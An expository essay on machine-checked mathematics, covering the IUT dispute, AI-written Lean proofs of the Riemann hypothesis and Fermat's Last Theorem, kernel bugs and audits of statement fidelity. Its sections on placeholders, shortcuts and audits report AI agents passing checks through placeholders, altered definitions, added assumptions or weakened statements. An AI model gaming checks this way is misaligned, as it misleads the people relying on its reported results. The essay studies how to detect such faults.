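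In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a claimed proof in four long papers that set out a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Mochizuki (2026) outlines the idea in *On the Formalization of IUT*. The numbers give rise to a curve, and the curve's height, h, measures its size. The theory is supposed to show that N times h equals h, up to a small error, for some large number N. If the error is at most C, then N × h ≤ h + C, so h is at most C/(N − 1). This limit on the height then leads to the conjecture.

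The two quantities have to be on the same scale before anyone can compare them. Mochizuki works with separate copies of the same arithmetic and links them by a map that behaves like raising numbers to the power N. Such a map preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. He compares the copies in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in 2018 and discussed this step with Mochizuki for a week. They reported that he could not give them a convincing argument for it, and they gave a reason to think it could not work. Identifying the copies with one another consistently requires rescaling the quantities so much that the resulting inequality is too weak to prove the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory into a different one. The proof appeared in 2021 in a journal run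 by Mochizuki's institute. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that the distinct versions of arithmetic the theory needs do exist, but that Mochizuki's papers lack an adequate way of producing them.

Project LANA, an international group based at ZEN University in Japan, has been trying since 2023 to prepare the theory for checking in Lean. It published an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members of the project still find the step to Corollary 3.12 unclear. The papers do not clearly explain why two calculations that Mochizuki treats as equivalent have to agree. The project has not decided whether this is a real gap or its members have not understood the theory deeply enough.

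The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *Various and Sundry* (2026), concluded that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had placed it, and that the published paper was therefore not a proof. He called this a non-expert opinion. A commenter objected, quoting LANA's report. LANA agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix describe would fail, but does not think that Mochizuki's argument relies on that comparison. In LANA's reading, the argument depends on a different compatibility condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which the project cannot prove. Woit answered that the practical situation had not changed since 2018. He seems right about that, because LANA's analysis weakens the case that the step is impossible but does not supply the missing argument.

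Mochizuki is leading a separate attempt to formalize the theory and describes the disputed logic as simple. He sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate this logic in a form that is hard to misread. His plan has five stages. In April 2026 the work was in an early part of the first, with only a skeleton of the code for the disputed step. Skeletal code that assumes the disputed point can pass Lean's checks without resolving the dispute.

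The dispute lacks two of the five features. Nobody has written out the crucial step so that other specialists can check it locally, and the parties do not agree that the objection exposes an error. Lean cannot check the step until someone turns it into exact statements, which LANA is finding difficult.

A different proof could settle the conjecture first. In *Levent Alpöge*, Hunt (2026) reported on December 8 that Alpöge and an unnamed colleague had announced results that include a general form of the abc conjecture, obtained with heavy use of Anthropic's model Claude. They had released 41 files of Lean statements, with placeholders where the proofs should go. A complete proof would show that the conjecture is true without showing that Mochizuki's argument works.

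### Formal correctness and the value of a proof

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do, including helping them understand mathematical structures.

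A correct proof may lack value because nobody has any use for the theorem. A computer could print correct proofs of unrelated sums forever, and mathematicians would learn nothing from them. A proof of an important theorem may also fail to show why the theorem is true. Thurston thought that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, reflected a wish for understanding more than doubt about the result. Weatherall and Wolfson also quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who held that inadequate definitions are usually the main difficulty in checking a proof. Readers are more troubled by not knowing what the author means than by not knowing whether it is right.

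The other half of the thesis, that formal correctness is not necessary, is harder to defend. Weatherall and Wolfson give no example of an accepted proof that cannot be formalized in any system, and they doubt that one exists. If existing systems could not express a good argument, logicians could try to build one that did. Weatherall and Wolfson argue instead that no particular system is essential. Gerhard Gentzen proved that the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic are consistent, using methods that go beyond those axioms, and mathematicians value the proof anyway. Weatherall and Wolfson add that mathematicians almost never resolve a dispute by formalizing the argument. The Kepler conjecture is only a partial exception, because the referees doubted their own ability to check the proof more than the proof itself.

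They also point to failed proofs that turned out to be fruitful. In 1900 Henri Poincaré wrongly asserted that any three-dimensional space that resembles a sphere in certain measurable respects must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample and posed a better question, the Poincaré conjecture, and mathematicians have won several Fields Medals at least partly for work that grew out of it. A mistaken argument can therefore help a field a great deal. But anyone who had relied on the original claim would have relied on something false, so the example is no reason to care less about correctness when checking whether a claim is true.

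Weatherall and Wolfson also explain why formal checking agrees so well with mathematicians' own judgement. Logicians designed formal systems to capture the kinds of argument that mathematicians already used successfully, and adjusted those systems until they succeeded. On this account, mathematicians had largely worked out which arguments to accept before anyone wrote the rules that a kernel now applies.

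## AI-written proofs checked by machine

Referees had spent years reading Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture before he began to formalize it. By 2026, AI systems were writing formal proofs that nobody had read in any form. The most prominent is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ. For a number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends the function to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, so they all lie on one line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would put the tightest possible limit on the error when mathematicians estimate how many primes lie below a given number.

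Before November 2026, mathematicians could show only that some share of these zeros lie on the line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives the best result up to that summer as about 42 percent. In August, a staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude to attempt the full hypothesis, and the model raised the proven share to more than 66 percent. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and a Lean version followed.

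Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the full proof with Claude. He released the code and a four-page note but no paper, explaining in the note that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. The code proves five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

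On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Even if they had found none, specialists would have had to work through the 940 pages before accepting the result.

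### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, had posted four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

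The Lean and Mathlib communities could answer the first question without opening Alpöge's code, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The number 1 needs an exception because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no natural value there. Other AI-written proofs can fail at this first question. Of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

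Compiling a Lean project means processing every file, which can require a very large machine. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof was more than 13 million lines long. Buzzard put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that even on this machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

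Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, and all got the same raw proof file. A hardware fault or an altered copy of the code would probably have produced a different file. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who published one of the fullest records, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

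If the code compiles, it proves some theorem, but not necessarily the intended one. In a project of this size, one file might change what a term in the statement refers to, so that a theorem with the right name is about something much easier. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contains the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found that they were the same. Buzzard had run one of these programs, comparator, on the Fermat proof.

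For the last question, the checkers worked from an export, a data file that spells out every definition and proof. A checker reads the export without running any of the author's code, so malicious instructions in the code cannot interfere with it. Rubinstein replayed every module through Lean's kernel. He also ran nanoda, an independently written kernel, on the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) that the five theorems depend on. Neither kernel found an error. Other people ran several more checkers, written in different programming languages. The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) records that two kernels had accepted the whole proof by 23:51 UTC on the day of its release.

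The people who checked the Riemann proof needed large computers, software that others had prepared and a statement of the theorem that experts had already read. Unlike the Kepler referees, they did not have to follow the argument.

### Placeholders and shortcuts

Lean code can compile even though part of the proof is missing. People drafting a proof often use a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result for the time being. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs by AI models because they relied on this placeholder. Such gaps are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any placeholder. The list for the Riemann proof contains only the three standard axioms, so the five theorems do not depend on a placeholder.

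Other shortcuts do not appear in the list. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in one project with a large group of AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Such a shortcut makes the statement easier to prove by changing its meaning. The comparison with Mathlib protects the Riemann proof against this because the statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

The official Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It treats the marks that Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem as enough for everyday work, but recommends always using comparator for a proof that might be malicious.

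AI-written proofs can pass weak checks without exploiting a bug in Lean, by using placeholders or altered definitions. The stronger checks take little work compared with writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### A bug in the kernel

All of this depends on the kernel, which is also a program that people wrote. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

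The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator describes what happened in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it. The kernel had left out a check on one kind of definition, which was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. Nanoda did make that check, but the version used was outdated and had an unrelated mistake that the current version had already fixed.

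Nobody defended the disproof after Gopinathan showed the contradiction. Even when the fault is in the checker, a proof of a contradiction rules out the kind of disagreement that has prolonged the dispute over Mochizuki's work.

Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which takes a lot of memory. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, considers this unnecessary. A programming language can ensure that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

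Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence for the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these mistakes to announce a false theorem, so they are not quite the kind of case Paulson had in mind, but they show that a second kernel can stop errors that the first one misses. The Collatz disproof got through only because it combined two separate mistakes in two programs.

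### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Adding more checkers makes a shared failure less likely, but each may still contain mistakes. Breitner wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it.

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has one proof that covers everything it will ever check. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means the objects in the collection can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes all the theorems true. No interpretation can make a contradiction true,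 so con-leche cannot accept one. The program is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The correctness proof still relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Relying on the kernel looks circular, since a bug in it could have let through a faulty proof. But the proof would have had to trigger such a bug, and people can recheck this one proof with other programs. Some consistency assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system with a usable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

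Mathematicians know fairly precisely how strong the assumption is. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the claim that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, also proved that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this stronger set theory. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in that form, so a mathematician who accepts the set theory has no separate reason to worry about Lean's less familiar logic.

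A correct checker can also give wrong results if the compiler that turns it into a running program has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

The remaining problem is the size of some projects. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. The current way of running external checkers does not scale to such projects, because it rechecks everything each time. Developers are working on methods that would recheck only what has changed.

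### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians may learn a lot from a formal proof or almost nothing. An AI system wrote the Fermat proof, which was more than 13.4 million lines long, in 11 days. It follows an account of Andrew Wiles's argument from 1995. Buzzard had already been 99.9 percent sure that the theorem's proof was sound, and wrote in *FLT* that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the new work. He was impressed, though, that AI could now formalize thousands of pages of existing literature, and so might expose gaps in other parts of number theory. He had been formalizing a more modern proof himself, and did not think that Anthropic had made his work redundant. He still plans to produce a document that people can use to explore the argument.

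The Riemann proof settled an open question, but at first hardly anyone could say how. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* gives an outline in three steps:

1. Methods from number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The bound applies throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the zero would leave a trace in these sums that the bound rules out. So there are no zeros to the right.
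3. A symmetry of the function pairs each zero to the left of the line with one to the right. So there are none to the left either, apart from the known ones at −2, −4 and so on.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The first is more difficult and draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by November 22 it had reached 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. These gaps would leave the theorem unproved if the guide were the only argument for it, but the Lean proof has no such gaps. They show how much of the argument people still have to put into ordinary mathematical language.

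Formal checking can make it safer to rewrite a proof so that it is easier to understand. On November 25, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Shortening a prose proof this much risks losing a necessary step. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it.

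Even a shorter proof does not explain the result, and few people will read 300,000 lines of code. Torres reports that Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from November 20 by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow was readable. One about the related Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. The August result was better digested when it reached readers, because mathematicians had condensed the argument first.

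### Can a checked AI proof justify belief in a theorem?

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that, beyond any lack of understanding, proofs by language models cannot give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They compare such proofs to the Miller–Rabin test, which tries randomly chosen values to look for evidence that a number is not prime. Each trial misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so the chance of missing one in 20 independent trials is less than one in a trillion. Passing all 20 is excellent evidence that a number is prime, but mathematicians do not call it a proof.

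Tanswell and Berg begin with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke defined "quus", an operation that matches addition until the numbers are larger than any people have used so far, and then gives different results. A model learns from a finite set of examples, which fit quus as well as they fit addition, so no record of correct answers can show that the model has learned the right concept. The same is true of people in principle, but they reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows people rarely diverge in this way. Models, by contrast, already make strange and unpredictable mistakes.

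Tanswell and Berg do not think that human checking solves the problem. The machine does the creative work, and a person has to watch for rare errors, which people are bad at. Mathematicians have learned where other mathematicians tend to go wrong, but a model can go wrong anywhere, and its fluent prose makes mistakes harder to see. Tanswell and Berg are also not satisfied with autoformalization, in which AI translates an ordinary proof into a formal language, because the translating model might have learned the wrong concepts too. If it adds an assumption or changes the theorem, the proof assistant may approve a different argument from the original.

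These are good reasons not to trust a long prose proof just because a reliable model wrote it, but they are much weaker objections to the Riemann proof. If Claude had used some deviant form of addition in the ten-millionth line, that step would have broken the rules and the kernels would have rejected it. The checkers did not have to rely on a translation either, because the statement was already in Mathlib and they were not using the code to verify a prose proof. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who argues that a model's unreliability does not matter when it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated. Their reply is mostly about the different task of translating informal proofs.

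They also object that someone can subvert a machine, whereas it is hard to imagine a cyberattack making anyone doubt Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. This objection does apply, and the false Collatz disproof shows that the concern is practical. They add that people who inspected the checker's output for signs of trouble would again be watching for rare errors. But people can inspect the checker instead, and for con-leche they have a proof that covers every future run. For a false Riemann theorem to be accepted, several separately written checkers would now have to fail on the same file. This is extremely unlikely, but that judgement rests on experience of how computers behave.

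Thomas Tymoczko made a similar point in 1979 about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which he thought rested partly on an experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the next year that traditional proofs also depend on an empirical assumption, that people have done the calculations correctly. This reply seems right, and because referees often miss errors, that assumption is less secure than the one behind the Riemann proof.

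Tymoczko also held that a rational person should be able to grasp a proof as a whole. Nobody can yet do this with the Riemann proof. But Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that the classification of finite simple groups fails the same test, and that mathematicians broadly accept it despite expecting errors in its proof, which takes up thousands of pages by many authors. If mathematical justification requires a proof that one person can take in, the Riemann hypothesis still lacks that justification. This is a reason to want a better proof, but not to doubt the theorem.

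*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof is by definition something that people can share and make sense of, and that gives them insight. Alpöge's code is easy to share, since strangers on different machines checked the same file within a day, but it offers little understanding or insight. The definition describes well what mathematicians usually hope to get from a proof, but it is too strict as a test of whether to rely on a theorem. Number theorists who proved results that assume the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption without waiting for anyone to finish explaining the proof.

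## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement attached to it. Statement fidelity is a separate requirement that the statement, with the definitions it uses, says what its author or reader meant. The kernel cannot check this because the file does not contain what they meant, so someone has to judge it by comparing the code with an idea or a passage of prose.

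### False statements and weak statements

In a short example on Xena, Kevin Buzzard uses two lines of Lean to define a statement named after Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway because it is properly formed. The statement should have required a, b and c to be positive.

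People would soon find this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement and anyone who tried would probably notice the counterexample. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. If a and b are real numbers that are at least 0, then √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. For 2 and 8, this gives 4 ≤ 5. Suppose an AI agent writes "at least 1" instead of "at least 0". The new statement is true, it can keep the old name, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. But the statement no longer covers pairs such as 1/4 and 1.

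Adding a hypothesis or narrowing the conclusion weakens a statement. Dropping a hypothesis strengthens it, which does no harm if someone proves it, because the stronger theorem implies the intended one.

### Default values

Another change to the same inequality is harder to classify. Suppose the agent assumes only that a + b is at least 0. This allows a = 10 and b = −1, whose product has no real square root. The statement is still provable because Lean's square root function returns 0 for negative numbers, so for this pair the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5.

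In Lean, every function must have a value for every input, so its library needs default values for cases that mathematicians leave undefined. The best-known default is x/0 = 0. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) explains why many proof assistants adopt it. Some laws of division then need no conditions. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds even when z is 0, because both sides are 0. Other laws still need conditions, such as x/x = 1, which holds only when x is not 0. Lean users in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2023) mention a similar convenience in calculus. They can change variables in an integral without first checking that the integral exists, because both sides of the formula default to 0 if it does not.

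A system can instead require a proof at every division that the divisor is not 0, or use a logic in which even x = x fails when x is undefined. Paulson finds the second option less natural than a default value.

Lean's default value for division by 0 cannot introduce a contradiction, because Lean's division is a well-defined operation that agrees with ordinary division except when the divisor is 0. The reader has to remember which operation is meant only when the theorem itself mentions division. Otherwise the theorem keeps its usual meaning, even if its proof divides by 0 somewhere.

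Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, which people and models easily overlook. Mickus and Petkevičius watched a DeepSeek model work on a research problem involving the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. The code contained 12^(1/7), but Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division and rounded it down to 0, so the result was 12⁰, or 1. The code compiled without any warning that the number had changed.

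### How much a reader has to check

A mistake like this in a helper lemma, one of a proof's intermediate results, would not make the final theorem false, even in a proof with millions of lines. Mickus and Petkevičius give the example of a helper lemma that log(x/x) = 0 for every x. It holds at x = 0 only because Lean sets both 0/0 and log 0 to 0. But it is true of the functions as Lean defines them, and the kernel has checked that the final theorem follows. If the agent had meant the lemma to say something else, either the rest of the proof would have failed or the difference did not matter.

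A reader therefore needs to check only the final statement and every definition it relies on, stopping at definitions from a library they already trust. Mickus and Petkevičius call this the statement closure. The reader needs to read a helper lemma only if its proof is missing, because the theorem then rests on an unproved claim.

The intermediate steps can be clumsy without affecting correctness. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured the formal proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's release. In 40 percent of the proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib. This makes the proofs harder to learn from, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

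How much a person checking a statement must read depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) used 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI agent had translated into Lean. Misstatements are relatively unlikely because these conjectures generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a more sophisticated function, but Mathlib already defines that function, so the statement is only two lines.

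At the other extreme, the proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 extra lines of code. Mathlib lacks several of the notions the statement uses, such as the cycle class map, which connects shapes defined by equations with a more abstract description of a space. Nobody has proved the conjecture in this form, so anyone who read the extra code would learn only what the conjecture states.

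An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, so their definitions come from TauCeti, a library in which AI systems write and review the code while people set the direction. Even after the proof was finished, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

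Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong and described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But this protects only against mistakes that would make the theorem false. If a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, or if the code defined "simple" too narrowly, the theorem would become easier to prove. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

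Writing a good formal statement can take expertise even when nobody intends to prove it. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 formal statements by hand, each expressing the main result of a paper published since 2020. People reviewed every statement, and an AI system then audited them. The published dataset contains no formal proofs.

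### Audits of AI-written statements

Several groups have compared AI-written Lean statements with the prose they are supposed to match. The largest mismatches are easy to see. For example, Buzzard found that for roughly 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems, the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement.

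This count does not show that the other 252 statements are right. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that many of the formal and informal versions in the release differ "in subtle or significant ways", but do not give a number.

In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the subtler kind of mismatch. Their AI agents translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. One agent wrote each statement, another compared it with the source, and a third repaired it if the two did not match. Other agents then proved the results. If they failed repeatedly, they could add an assumption that seemed to be missing. All 20 projects compiled without placeholders.

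Four experts then compared the final statements with the papers, with two experts reading each paper. They judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7 percent) faithful. The 21 unfaithful items were spread over seven papers, about a third of the total, and the worst of these had six unfaithful items out of 24. Nothing in Lean's output distinguished these seven papers from the others.

In one of the 21, the original claim disappeared completely. The source states that a moving point settles down in a strong sense if the space around it has a certain property. The Lean version states only that if the space has this property, then the space has this property. Its proof is a single word, the name of the function that returns its input. The agent that compared statements with the source had approved the Lean version, apparently because the paper says only "by a similar argument" and leaves the reader to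 work out what follows.

Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on a public platform where people and AI systems are looking for faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. The platform marked five as proved, but Mickus and Petkevičius gave full credit to only three. The other two cover only particular numbers, while the original claims are general.

Of the five unfinished projects, two have faithful statements but lack a proof of one step. The other three have targets stronger than their sources, because the targets omit five unproved assumptions on which the original proposals depend. Proofs of these targets would be welcome, but the proposals do not show how to find them. The result of three out of ten therefore reflects both misleading labels and incomplete work. The audit also had only one auditor, who relied on the platform's own report that the proofs had passed.

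The same study shows that an AI agent can produce many correct theorems without making progress. Over a two-day session, the DeepSeek model proved 21 theorems related to one of the stronger targets, but none brought that target closer to a proof. Two were about the wrong arrangement of data, because the model had misinterpreted what the number 1,152 counted in the project's files.

An earlier attempt to translate whole books went much worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the translations. Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, and a user who looked through the formalized statements could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that the results proved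 from an algebraic geometry book were exactly the ones already in Mathlib. These forum comments are about individual books, so they do not give an error rate for the whole project. But the errors got through Meta's fidelity checks, which relied mainly on other AI systems.

### AI models as judges of fidelity

If AI systems could reliably judge whether a formal statement is faithful to what was meant, people would have much less to read. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a tool called LeanTrail. For each definition or theorem in a paper, the tool picks out pieces of Lean code that might match, and a language model decides whether any of them has the same meaning. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete. The model isn't given that result, so it can't affect the model's judgment of whether the statement is faithful.

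Two people familiar with Lean agreed on the right answers for 98 items from three projects. Over three runs each, Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 91.8 percent of the items correctly and GPT-6 Sol classified 92.5 percent. These figures make the task look easier than it is, because about half the items had no counterpart in either the code or the project's written plan for it, and both models almost always recognized this.

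The models made different mistakes on the harder cases. When Gemini labeled an item fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it correctly labeled only 52.4 percent of the fully formalized items. It rejected the others over differences that the annotators considered immaterial, such as a rounded threshold. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so both percentages could change a lot in a larger test. Repeating the test would not help much, since each model gave nearly the same answers on every run.

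In one item in the test, the Lean version of a theorem reverses the order of two phrases. The theorem, which is about sets of whole numbers, states that there is a constant c that works for every set. The Lean version states that for every set there is a constant c that works. This is weaker, just as "everyone has a birthday" is weaker than "there is a day on which everyone was born". A reader can easily miss the difference because all the right symbols are there.

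GPT-6 Sol's excessive caution is the safer fault for anyone deciding whether to rely on a theorem, because it leads to extra reading rather than false confidence. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every report that an item is fully formalized.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The audits so far concern statements. Readers may also want to know whether a paper's prose proof is right, and a Lean proof of the same theorem may not show this. Bastounis and colleagues give a small example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiles even though the argument it was asked to translate is wrong.

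They found similar differences in a much more important case. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time. The company published a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a derivative. Let F be a smooth function with average 0 on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction. Then N⁻¹F is the function with average 0 whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m. The bound depends on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 in the paper and up to order m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem.

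The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. We can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k:

1. Taking m derivatives of a wave can multiply its size by about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can multiply it by another |k|.
2. If we have a limit on m + 4 derivatives of F, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. After step 1, about 1/|k|³ is left.
3. In two dimensions, these terms add up to a finite total, which gives the paper's bound.
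4. The Lean proof instead arranges to have terms of about 1/|k|⁴ left. These also have a finite total, but getting them takes one more derivative of F.

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about F. In another part of the proof, which limits the effect of pressure, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean one.

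They argue that the Lean code does not check either passage in the paper, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that either passage is wrong, and they accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct. Avigad and colleagues also have little doubt about the result, though they find most of the prose proof incomprehensible.

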